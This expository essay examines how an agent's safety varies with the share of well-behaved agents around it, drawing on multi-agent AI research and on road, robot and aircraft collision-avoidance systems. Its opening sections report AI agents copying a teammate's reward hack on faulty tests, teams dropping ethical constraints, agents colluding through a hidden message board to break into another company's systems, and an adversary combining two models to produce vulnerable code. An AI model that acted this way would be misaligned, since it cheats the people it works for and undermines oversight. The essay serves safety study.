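# How AI Safety Depends on the Share of Other Agents That Are Also Well Behaved

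## What it means for an agent's safety to depend on other agents

A coding agent that follows its rules when it works alone may break them in a team where other agents already have. Suppose someone gives the agent a programming problem, a set of tests, and an instruction not to cheat on the tests. One test contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it. Working alone, the agent writes a correct program, reports the faulty test and stops. In a team, it first reads the shared record, sees that a teammate passed with code that just returns the answer the faulty test expects, and does the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments of this kind and found that one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time alone and 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

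An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, for example by reading files, running code and sending messages. Most current agents run on a language model, a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean that an individual system acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. The coding agent's behaviour is called reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

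### Safety as a function of the share

We can measure how one agent's safety depends on other agents by tracking how it changes as the fraction of well-behaved agents around it goes from 0 to 1. Let p be that fraction, and call the agent being measured the focal agent. An agent is well behaved if it follows the safety rule in question, regardless of who built it or what model it runs on. Let S(p) be the focal agent's safety at that fraction, meaning the probability that a task, a meeting or a day of operation passes without harm. If eight of the ten agents around the focal agent follow the rule, a test yields S(0.8). If two of those eight are then replaced with rule-breakers, and the task and instructions stay the same, the same test yields S(0.6).

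"Harm" here can mean harm that the focal agent does, as when the coding agent cheats, or harm that it suffers. Hammond and colleagues use "safety" for preventing harm from an entity and "security" for preventing harm to it. An agent that does nothing wrong can still suffer harm because it relied on someone who lied. In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, the accuracy of the weakest models fell to about 62 percent, while that of the strongest stayed near 85 percent.

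Finally, the harm may come from the agents' combined behavior, with no single agent to blame. Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Each agent tried to get its own jobs through by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One agent polling like this might be a nuisance, but many of them together nearly stopped the queue.

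### The shapes the curve can take

The figures below are invented. They give the number of tasks out of 100 that pass without harm at five different shares.

| Shape | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Gradual | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Threshold | 20 | 20 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| Non-monotone | 90 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 95 |

If the curve is flat, the focal agent's safety does not depend on the other agents, so it can be tested alongside any mix of them. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this in Vaid's experiments, where it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

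On a gradual curve, every change in the share of well-behaved agents affects safety. In the invented row, raising that share by ten percentage points saves four tasks in a hundred, whatever the starting share. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, observed roughly this kind of response. They had twelve language-model agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and replaced some of them with committed agents, which always chose dismissal whatever the others did. With two, four and five committed agents, the average probability that an honest agent would dismiss the alert was 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners, so the experiment is better evidence of the shape of the response than of how strongly agents conform without such a reward.

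A threshold is a share of well-behaved agents at which safety changes abruptly. In the invented row, it lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the share from 0 to 0.5 saves no tasks because it stops short of the threshold.

In the non-monotone case, a population in which some agents follow the rule can be more dangerous than one in which none do. For example, suppose a share p of drivers keep right, the rest keep left, and drivers meet at random. Two drivers clash when their habits differ, which happens in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of meetings. That fraction is zero when everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and one half when the population is evenly split.

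The road example also shows why it matters whether S measures harm to one driver or to the whole system. A focal driver who keeps right clashes with a fraction 1 − p of the drivers it meets, so its own safety rises steadily with p. The safety of the whole system, however, is lowest in the middle of the range. Moving from p = 0 to p = 0.5 makes the focal driver safer but the road more dangerous, so someone who measured only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

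Plotting safety as a curve over p also assumes that history does not matter. Suppose that safety collapses when the share falls below 0.6 but recovers only when it climbs back above 0.8. At p = 0.7 the population can then be in either state, depending on its history, so S(0.7) has two values. Under this effect, called hysteresis, restoring the old share does not restore the old behaviour. Magistrali and Shani found little sign of it in their alert task. Average behaviour moved back towards its original level after honest agents replaced the committed ones, whether the pressure had lasted five rounds or thirty. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports one population that kept its changed behaviour after the committed agents left and another that recovered. Removing the bad agents is therefore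 a remedy only where the change is reversible.

### What the share does and does not count

Agents can each be well behaved by their own rules and still fail together because those rules differ. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the driving conventions of two countries. One learned to yield to emergency vehicles by pulling over to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling over to the left, as in India. Although each followed the rule it had learned, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The share of well-behaved agents, p, is therefore meaningful only once the rule is specified. If "well behaved" means following one's own local rule, p was 1 and the road was still blocked. If it means following one common rule, p was one half.

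Agents can also be similar without behaving well. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. That did no harm, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other and both lose if both do it, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. Populations of near-copies are prone to correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same moment for the same reason. In a given situation, nearly all of them may follow the rule or nearly all may break it, so p would rarely take an intermediate value.

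An agent rarely meets the whole population, so it responds to the local share, the fraction of well-behaved agents among those it meets or observes. Agents near a cheater can therefore misbehave even when the overall share is close to 1. Vaid placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Counting only that planted cheater, the overall share was 99.6 percent, but the local share for the cheater's six neighbours was five in six, or 83 percent. As copying spread, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while those with none cheated 2 percent of the time.

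Local shares also vary by chance, which can hide a threshold in how each agent responds. Suppose an agent remembers its last five partners and breaks the rule as soon as one of the five has broken it. If partners come at random from a large population, the chance that all five were well behaved is p⁵, which is 0.95 at p = 0.99, 0.59 at p = 0.9 and 0.33 at p = 0.8. Averaged over many such agents, S(p) is a smooth curve with no threshold, even though each agent's response is all or nothing. A gradual curve for a population is therefore weak evidence that its members respond gradually.

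In small groups, the well-behaved share depends noticeably on whether the focal agent counts itself. With five committed agents among twelve, the share is 7 in 12 with the focal agent and 6 in 11 without it. Magistrali and Shani computed their forecast both ways and got 0.680 and 0.691, on either side of the 0.685 they measured. The gap is small in this case but grows as the group shrinks.

Lastly, the number of cheating agents can matter separately from their share. One cheater in a team of four is the same share as 64 in a population of 256, but if a single visible example is enough to set off copying, the team is at as much risk with one cheater as the population is with 64. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) varied the number while holding the share fixed by showing coding agents three, five or ten programs,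 all from an agent that had learned to cheat. One model's rate of cheating was 9 percent with three programs, 25 percent with five and 41 percent with ten.

Group size can matter even when the group's composition stays the same. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had identical agents play a game in which pairs score by choosing the same word. For one pair of words, a Llama model on its own preferred the first, but groups of six or more settled on the second. Smaller groups did not show this reversal. A curve over p measured at one population size may therefore not hold at another, and would need to be tested there.

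### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

Hammond and colleagues argue, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce disastrous outcomes. This can happen in several ways. Agents that faithfully serve different people inherit the conflicts between those people. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound when others build on its output. Agents can also combine their abilities to do things none could do alone. As an example of this, they cite an experiment in which an adversary split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. The adversary succeeded less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone and 43 percent of the time with both.

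Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formally proves the pooling argument with a counterexample. It has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and a single rule that anyone who holds both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f, which is forbidden. One agent holds only u₁ and another holds only u₂, so neither can reach f alone, but together they can. The example is deliberately tiny, and Spera grants that the underlying mathematics is familiar. It shows that when a dangerous outcome requires two capabilities at once, checking agents one by one cannot guarantee that the pair is safe. How often real systems meet that condition is an empirical question. Spera found dependencies that require two or more capabilities at once in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded runs of multi-tool tasks, but these were ordinary dependencies, not routes to anything forbidden.

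Strictly, these arguments concern the gap in safety between an agent alone and an agent in entirely good company, rather than the slope of S(p). In Spera's example neither agent breaks a rule, so p is 1 throughout. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, measured that gap directly. They gave the same business tasks to a single Claude model and to a team of agents running on that model, and had people rate 74 of the resulting consultancy proposals for ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent's proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. Agents with narrow assignments dropped ethical constraints that a single agent kept, and agents who raised concerns were left out of later emails.

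The same study also has evidence on the slope. Across 90 differently organised teams, some of whose members had instructions to ignore ethics, the ethics score rose and the business score fell as the percentage of members without such instructions increased. Evaluating an agent in a group therefore means learning both how it fares when everyone else is well behaved and how quickly that changes as fewer of them are. A test in isolation measures neither directly. At best it stands in for the right-hand end of the curve, where all four rows of the invented table are 95, so it could not distinguish between them.

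Better training of individual agents sometimes also improves their behavior as a team. When Shen and colleagues used a newer Claude model, the ethics gap between the team and the single agent fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks. On a news recommendation task the gap stayed at 0.14, even though both the single agent and the team had improved. The two GPT models they tried showed no consistent gap. Testing an agent in isolation is therefore informative for some models on some tasks, but those tests alone can't show which ones.

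Developers have been slow to run the other kind of test. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation, one of them quite basic, in the documents that companies publish with new models. The incidents he reviews also show why observing agents outside such tests is a poor substitute. In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation, and at least one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. This looks like a steep S(p), but the agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may have influenced one another to misbehave, or agents already inclined to cheat may have found one another. Distinguishing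 between these explanations requires an experiment in which researchers set the share of well-behaved agents.

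## Safety rules that need both parties to follow them

Some safety rules work only if both agents in an encounter follow them. For example, two cars can warn each other by radio only if both have radios. The share of well-behaved agents, p, matters for these rules because it determines how often two such agents meet.

### Encounter arithmetic

Suppose agents from a large population meet in random pairs, and each follows the rule with probability p, independently of the other. Both follow it in a fraction p² of meetings, neither does in (1 − p)², and exactly one does in 2p(1 − p). The last expression has a factor of 2 because either agent could be the one that follows the rule.

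| p | Both follow, p² | Exactly one, 2p(1 − p) | Neither, (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

When half the agents follow a rule that needs both parties, only a quarter of meetings are protected. The same increase in p, the share of agents that follow the rule, protects more meetings when p is already high. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 protects another 3 meetings in 100, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 protects another 17. An agent that follows the rule is protected whenever its partner also does, which happens with probability p, so its own protection rises linearly with p.

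How much harm results depends on what happens in the mixed meetings. Let h₂, h₁ and h₀ be the probability of harm when two, one or neither of the agents follow the rule. The average harm per meeting is

H(p) = p²h₂ + 2p(1 − p)h₁ + (1 − p)²h₀.

If h₁ equals h₀, a lone complier achieves nothing and protection grows as p². If h₁ equals h₂, one complier is enough, so three quarters of meetings are protected at p = 0.5. If h₁ is halfway between h₀ and h₂, protection grows linearly with p. If h₁ is larger than h₀, as when one driver keeps right among drivers who keep left, the first few compliers increase the danger. None of these curves has a threshold, but their shape depends on h₁, so that is the number to find out for any such rule.

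### Radios in cars

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio is a case where h₁ equals h₀. An equipped car broadcasts its speed, heading and brake status over about 300 metres, and an app in the receiving car warns the driver of a likely crash. The signal reaches around corners, where cameras and radar can't detect other cars, but a car without a radio neither sends nor receives it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2014) argued that the technology would not develop without regulation, because early buyers would get no immediate benefit and no manufacturer would have a reason to go first.

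The agency then proposed to require the radios in all new cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) extends the p² calculation slightly. A warning about cross traffic at a junction requires both cars to have a radio, but only one of them needs the app. If a is the share of vehicles with both radio and app, and r the share with only a radio, the warning can work in a² + 2ar of meetings between two vehicles. The agency projected a = 0.337 and r = 0.221 for 2030. About 56 percent of vehicles would then have had a radio, but the warning could have worked in only 26 percent of meetings. A second app, for left turns, works only if the turning car has it, which lowers the figure to 19 percent.

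Most of the benefits would have come well after the costs. The agency expected costs of $3.7 to $4.8 billion and benefits of $1.3 to $1.6 billion in 2025, the fifth year of the scheme. It expected benefits to reach $13.3 to $17.7 billion by 2030, with costs almost unchanged. Because old vehicles stay on the road for decades, the junction warning would not have covered half of all meetings between vehicles until 2034, or nine tenths until 2044. At full adoption, the two apps would have prevented between 439,000 and 615,000 crashes a year. These projections assume that manufacturers would have added the apps voluntarily.

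Nobody got to test them, because NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023. Its notice in the Federal Register (2023) explains that a rival radio technology based on mobile phone standards had appeared, and that the communications regulator had opened more than half of the reserved frequencies to other uses. Competing technologies also complicate the arithmetic, because protection depends on the share of cars that use a common standard. If half of all cars carried one kind of radio and half carried another that could not communicate with it, every car would have a radio but only half of meetings would have protection.

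### Robots that split the swerve

Robots can also avoid each other without exchanging messages, provided each can rely on how the other will react. *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011) describes one such method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). Each robot observes the other's position and velocity and calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would keep them apart for a set time. It makes half of that change and leaves the other half to the other robot. If both do this, they will not collide within that time.

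Two round robots, each 1 metre wide, approach each other on parallel lines 0.6 metres apart. Their centres must be at least 1 metre apart for them to pass safely, so they need another 0.4 metres. If each moves 0.2 metres aside, they just clear each other, but if only one does, their centres are 0.8 metres apart and they collide.

That is the result if the compliant robot calculates only once. In practice it keeps recalculating, and each time it makes up half of the remaining shortfall. With five seconds to go and one calculation a second, the shortfall drops from 0.4 metres to 0.2, then 0.1, and after the fifth calculation to just over a centimetre, which a modest safety margin would cover. The compliant robot has then done nearly the whole swerve itself, so h₁ can be quite low even though the method assumes two compliers. But ORCA's guarantee no longer applies. Whether the robots collide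 depends on how early the compliant one notices the other and how sharply it can turn. A partner that swerves towards it would be harder to avoid than one that holds its course.

### Keeping a safe distance, and being blameless

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for automated cars that puts most of the burden of following safely on one party, the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the minimum distance between a rear car travelling at speed v_r and a front car travelling at speed v_f as

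d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ, when it may still be accelerating at up to a. The third is its stopping distance at b_min, the gentlest braking the rules allow it in an emergency. The last is the front car's stopping distance at b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for.

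Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set these values, so the ones here are illustrative. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, then d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41 metres.

RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if every car on a road with parallel lanes follows both rules. Two cars can collide only after coming too close both lengthways and sideways, and the response RSS requires at that point keeps them from touching. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, uses theorem-proving software to confirm the lengthways part of the model and describes how to carry such a proof over to the code that runs in a simulated car.

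If only one car complies, it still won't run into the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. But its own compliance doesn't stop the car behind from hitting it. On a single-lane road, its safety from behind depends on whether the following car also complies, which it does with probability p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, which cannot rule out a crash whatever it does.

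A car that follows the rules can therefore still crash. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. A rear car that kept exactly the required distance, and then responded as slowly and gently as the rules permit, would hit it at about 32 km/h. Under RSS the front car is responsible, because it braked harder than the rules allow. A compliant car causes no crashes at any value of p, but it is involved in fewer as p rises. Estimating how many it is involved in on real roads requires crash records. RSS also reduces the risk of such crashes by requiring a car to evade another's mistake whenever it can do so without causing a different accident.

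The value of b_max is an assumption about how other people drive. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, which developers must consider when they build safety models. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move, and they should keep the automated car safe without restricting it unnecessarily. A companion document covers how to choose and check the values, though IEEE cautions that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

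Writing the assumptions down also makes p the share of drivers who meet them. A human driver who has never heard of RSS counts as well behaved towards the car behind if she never brakes harder than b_max. That share can be much higher than the share of cars running the software, and engineers can estimate it by recording how people drive.

### Aircraft that agree on who climbs

Aviation has used a rule for two parties for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

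On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. According to aviation journalist Learmount's timeline from the flight recorders, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they had begun descending when their TCAS told them to climb. They kept descending, and the controller then repeated his order. The 757's crew had immediately obeyed their own TCAS, which told them to descend. The controller's order and the TCAS instructions were each meant to separate the aircraft, but both aircraft descended because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

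In a report quoted by FlightGlobal, German investigators concluded that the system's design requires pilots to follow its instructions, even against a controller's orders.

Überlingen shows that a mixed meeting can end in disaster, but a single case can't show how large h₁ is on average. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, estimated it by simulating 500,000 encounters modelled on US radar data, and also reproduced results from an earlier European model. The figures below give the risk of a near mid-air collision for an aircraft that follows its instructions, as a percentage of the risk when neither aircraft has TCAS.

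| The other aircraft | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its instruction | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Has TCAS but ignores its instruction | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

An aircraft that follows its instruction removes most of the risk even when the other aircraft ignores its own. But the remaining risk is six times as high in the US model, and ten times as high in the European one, as when both aircraft follow their instructions. The models differ partly because more of the US aircraft were in level flight, and TCAS predicts the path of a climbing or descending aircraft less accurately.

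Some of the remaining risk comes from TCAS itself. Espindle and colleagues separated near-collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those that happened only because an aircraft obeyed it. The near-collisions caused by obeying TCAS amounted to 4.27 percent of the original risk when the other aircraft ignored its instruction, compared with 0.31 percent when both complied. TCAS can therefore cause the kind of accident that happened at Überlingen, but in these simulations it prevented far more near-collisions than it caused.

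We assume that two crews who both ignore their instructions are no safer than two without TCAS. With the US figures, the formula for H(p) then gives a remaining risk across the whole population of 83 percent at p = 0.1, 30 percent at p = 0.5 and 4 percent at p = 0.9. If TCAS worked only when both crews complied, the remaining risk at p = 0.5 would be 75 percent.

The actual p may be low. *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020) reports a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, in which crews over central Europe flew only 38 percent of instructions correctly over twelve months. If such crews met at random, both would respond correctly in about 14 percent of encounters. The incorrect responses varied in severity, however. Some crews may have moved the right way but too slowly, which is better than ignoring the instruction, while 34 percent of aircraft moved in the wrong direction, which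 is probably worse than ignoring it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings of core European airspace and also found that crews often did not fly the instructions correctly, and that some aircraft were flying with TCAS out of service.

### Designing for the worst partner

An obvious response is to write rules that do not depend on how the partner behaves. In the RSS example, the rear car could allow for harder braking by the car ahead, up to an instant stop. The table shows how the longer gaps would affect a lane full of 5-metre cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with the other values as before.

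| Hardest braking allowed for (m/s²) | Required distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41 m | 1,940 |
| 10 | 49 m | 1,660 |
| No limit | 80 m | 1,050 |

Full protection against the car ahead nearly halves the capacity of the road and doesn't protect against the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme setting because normal traffic could not flow. They add that very defensive driving confuses human drivers, so some of this caution might create new risks. They say a car could avoid every situation in which another driver could cause a crash only by staying in the car park. The same trade-off exists for the two robots. If each always made the full swerve, either could avoid a partner that held its course, but two compliant robots would move twice as far apart as they needed to.

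It is more efficient to assume at first that the partner will cooperate, and to adjust if it doesn't. ORCA does this to some extent each time it recalculates, and RSS does it through the duty to evade. TCAS was supposed to do it by reversing an instruction that was not working. It failed to do so at Überlingen, although Espindle and colleagues note that a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the collision. Version 7.1 improved the reversal function, which in the European model lowered the remaining risk with an unresponsive partner from 23.1 to 20.2 percent. The risk between two compliant aircraft rose, but so slightly that it still rounds to 2.0 percent. The gain with an unresponsive partner was small because little time is left to react once TCAS can detect that the other aircraft is not responding.

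## Automated cars among human drivers: what changes as their share rises

Researchers have varied the share of automated agents most often in road traffic. Traffic engineers call the automated share of vehicles on a road the penetration rate, written p here. An automated car is not necessarily well behaved, though. In a simulation, it drives according to its programmer's assumptions, which vary widely.

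The effects of automated cars on traffic flow and on safety also need separate evidence. A few automated cars may break up a traffic jam, but we can't infer from that how many crashes they prevent.

### How researchers measure danger on the road

Most studies use microscopic simulation, in which a program moves every vehicle separately by a rule for how one car follows another. A common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration to

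a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The constants a and b are the car's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking deceleration. The desired gap s* is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an extra distance when it is closing in on the car ahead. At a steady 15 metres per second, the desired gap beyond the standstill distance is 22.5 metres for a driver with T = 1.5 seconds and 12 metres for an automated car with T = 0.8 seconds. The researcher can set p to any value and count what happens, but every driver in the simulation, human or automated, only follows the formula.

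In a driving simulator, a real person drives a virtual car among programmed vehicles, so the reactions are human but nobody can get hurt. Field tests put controlled cars on actual roads, but usually too few of them, and for too short a time, to measure crash rates. Crash records cover real harm, but only at the share of automated cars on the road at the time.

Because crashes are rare, simulation studies mostly count near misses, which engineers call conflicts. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by how fast it is closing. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 10 metres behind one travelling at 5, they will collide in one second unless somebody reacts. A conflict occurs when this time falls below a cut-off, which is 0.9 seconds in one of the studies below and 1.5 in another. Where paths cross, as at a roundabout, researchers use post-encroachment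 time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

These measures miss some dangers. If two cars are travelling 3 metres apart at the same motorway speed, their time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing, but they could crash if the front car braked even lightly. A fall in conflicts is therefore only indirect evidence of a fall in crashes.

### Smoothing traffic with a few cars

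Dense traffic can develop stop-and-go waves without any accident or bottleneck. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars come to a halt. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues reproduced this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. Within about 90 seconds, a steady wave had formed, and every car was speeding up and braking in turn. A computer then took over one car's speed while the person inside steered, and the wave soon disappeared. The controlled car held a steadier speed and let the gap in front of it absorb the fluctuations. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that fuel use fell by 43 percent and heavy braking events by 98 percent.

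The often repeated figure that about 5 percent of cars can damp such waves comes from one car in 22, or 4.5 percent. Ciaramaglia, Goatin and Puppo (2025), in *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay*, add the condition that the automated cars must be evenly spaced. Otherwise the traffic may need more of them.

Suppose 5 percent of the cars in a long single lane are controlled, in random order. The strings of human drivers between controlled cars would average 19 drivers but vary in length. About 70 percent of the human drivers would be in strings longer than the 21-driver string in the ring-road experiment. A controlled car might still calm a longer string, but the experiment did not test that.

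Researchers ran the largest open-road test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, driving 100 cars with modified cruise control among ordinary traffic. The project aimed to make freeway traffic at least 10 percent more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes one part of the test, in which a single car drove differently in one of the four lanes while a monitoring system tracked every vehicle on the road. Speeds behind that car oscillated less and differed less between vehicles, so damping also works outside a closed ring. This part of the test used only one car in one lane, so it doesn't show what share a whole motorway would need, and it measured speed rather than crashes.

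The cars on the ring road and in Nashville ran software written to damp waves, but automated cars in general may amplify them. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recorded journeys of human-driven and automated cars, then simulated traffic with different shares of each. In most conditions, an automated car was more likely than a human driver to amplify a slow fluctuation. At 10 metres per second, a road with only automated cars carried less traffic than one with only human drivers, because the automated cars kept longer time gaps. At 20 and 30 metres per second, it carried more because they kept shorter gaps.

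Lyu and colleagues also varied the order of the vehicles while holding the share of automated cars fixed. Clustering the automated cars increased flow at the higher speeds, because more of them followed each other at short gaps. But fluctuations also grew along each cluster. At 10 metres per second, with a high share of automated cars in clusters, one in twenty simulated 100-vehicle platoons enlarged a disturbance by a factor of around 3.5 or more between the first car and the last. The corresponding factor was at most 1.4 at 20 metres per second and below 1.05 at 30. Alternating human-driven and automated cars partly interrupted this growth.

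A 5 percent share of automated cars can be enough to calm traffic if the cars are well spread out and run software that damps stop-and-go waves. If "well behaved" means damping these waves, a road full of ordinary automated cars could have hardly any well-behaved vehicles.

### Simulated near misses

In the best-known pattern from the safety simulations, danger rises at low shares of automated cars and then falls. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2024) simulated 640 metres of a Californian freeway with a junction in *Assessing Traffic-Flow Safety at Various Levels of Autonomous-Vehicle Market Penetration*. They tuned the human drivers to match recordings of 4,824 vehicles from a June morning in 2005, took the automated cars' settings from an earlier report, and ran the simulation five times at each share from 10 to 90 percent. Conflicts between human-driven and automated cars rose until the share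 reached 30 percent and fell from 40 percent. Total conflicts, including those between two human drivers, peaked at 20 percent.

The first three columns of figures below are averages from Shin and colleagues. The last column is the total divided by the number of human-driven cars that would have passed in the 45 minutes analysed, given the traffic volumes they report.

| Share automated | All conflicts | Human with automated | Human car closing on an automated car ahead | All conflicts per 1,000 human-driven cars |
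|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 218 | 49 | 5 | 70 |
| 20% | 865 | 185 | 129 | 291 |
| 30% | 339 | 200 | 19 | 122 |
| 40% | 118 | 72 | 22 | 47 |
| 60% | 57 | 39 | 27 | 31 |
| 80% | 26 | 21 | 17 | 27 |
| 90% | 14 | 12 | 10 | 28 |

Every counted conflict involves at least one human-driven car, so the total has to approach zero as human drivers disappear. The risk per human-driven car stops falling once about 70 percent of cars are automated, so a person who kept driving would have been no safer at 90 percent than at 70 or 80.

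The number of conflicts in which a human driver nearly ran into an automated car follows the encounter arithmetic of the previous section. If cars are in random order and a share p of them are automated, the number of human drivers directly behind an automated car is proportional to p(1 − p). When the automated share was 30 percent or higher, there were between 2.2 and 2.5 such conflicts for every hundred drivers in that position. The risk per encounter was therefore almost constant, and the number of conflicts changed mainly because the number of encounters did.

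At 20 percent the same figure is 22 per hundred, about ten times as high. Conflicts between human drivers also quadrupled between 10 and 20 percent, then fell back. With only five runs at each share, one or two unusually congested runs could have produced this peak. Shin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation with a peak near 25 percent, so the peak may be real, but its exact location is very uncertain. They did no runs at 0 percent, so their results can't show whether the first automated cars made the road more dangerous than it was without any.

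Shin and colleagues recommend separate lanes for automated cars until their share passes 30 percent. In their simulation, reserving the two left-hand lanes cut conflicts from 865 to 127 at a share of 20 percent and from 339 to 117 at 30 percent. Separate lanes don't change the overall share, but they raise the share around each automated car, so fewer human drivers encounter one.

The share of automated cars made less difference at a junction with traffic lights. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) trained a program to control the signals and counted safety violations such as running a red light, braking hard or coming too close to another vehicle. Compared with no automated cars, violations were 9.3 percent lower at a 20 percent share and 13.0 percent lower at 40 percent. The reduction then shrank to 11 percent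 at a 60 percent share, 10 percent at 80 percent and 2 percent at 100 percent. They suggest that fully automated traffic coordinates too closely and develops unexpected collective behaviour. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the 20 runs at each share varied so much that even the largest difference, between 0 and 40 percent, is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, simulated a two-lane roundabout in which automated cars plan ahead by searching through possible moves. When 20 to 33 percent of the cars were automated, the rate of near misses, defined as a post-encroachment time under one second, was between 1.0 and 3.7 percent. It was 3.7 percent at a share of 43 percent, about 3.2 percent at 57 percent, and 0.9 percent at 67 percent and above. This suggests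 a threshold around 60 percent. The collision rate was 2 percent when half the cars were automated and zero when all were. But the half-automated roundabout had eight vehicles and the fully automated one had four, so some of the improvement may come from lighter traffic.

The choice of planning method also mattered more than the share. Lin and colleagues tested two rival game-theory planners, which had collision rates of 29 and 33 percent when half the cars were automated, and 11 and 16 percent when all were. A fully automated roundabout using either of these planners had a higher collision rate than a half-automated one using the better planner.

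*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) measured the percentage of vehicles that collided at least once in a simulated network of 14 intersections and nearly 8,000 vehicles. At some intersections, Fan replaced the traffic lights with robot vehicles that had learned by trial and error when to stop and go.

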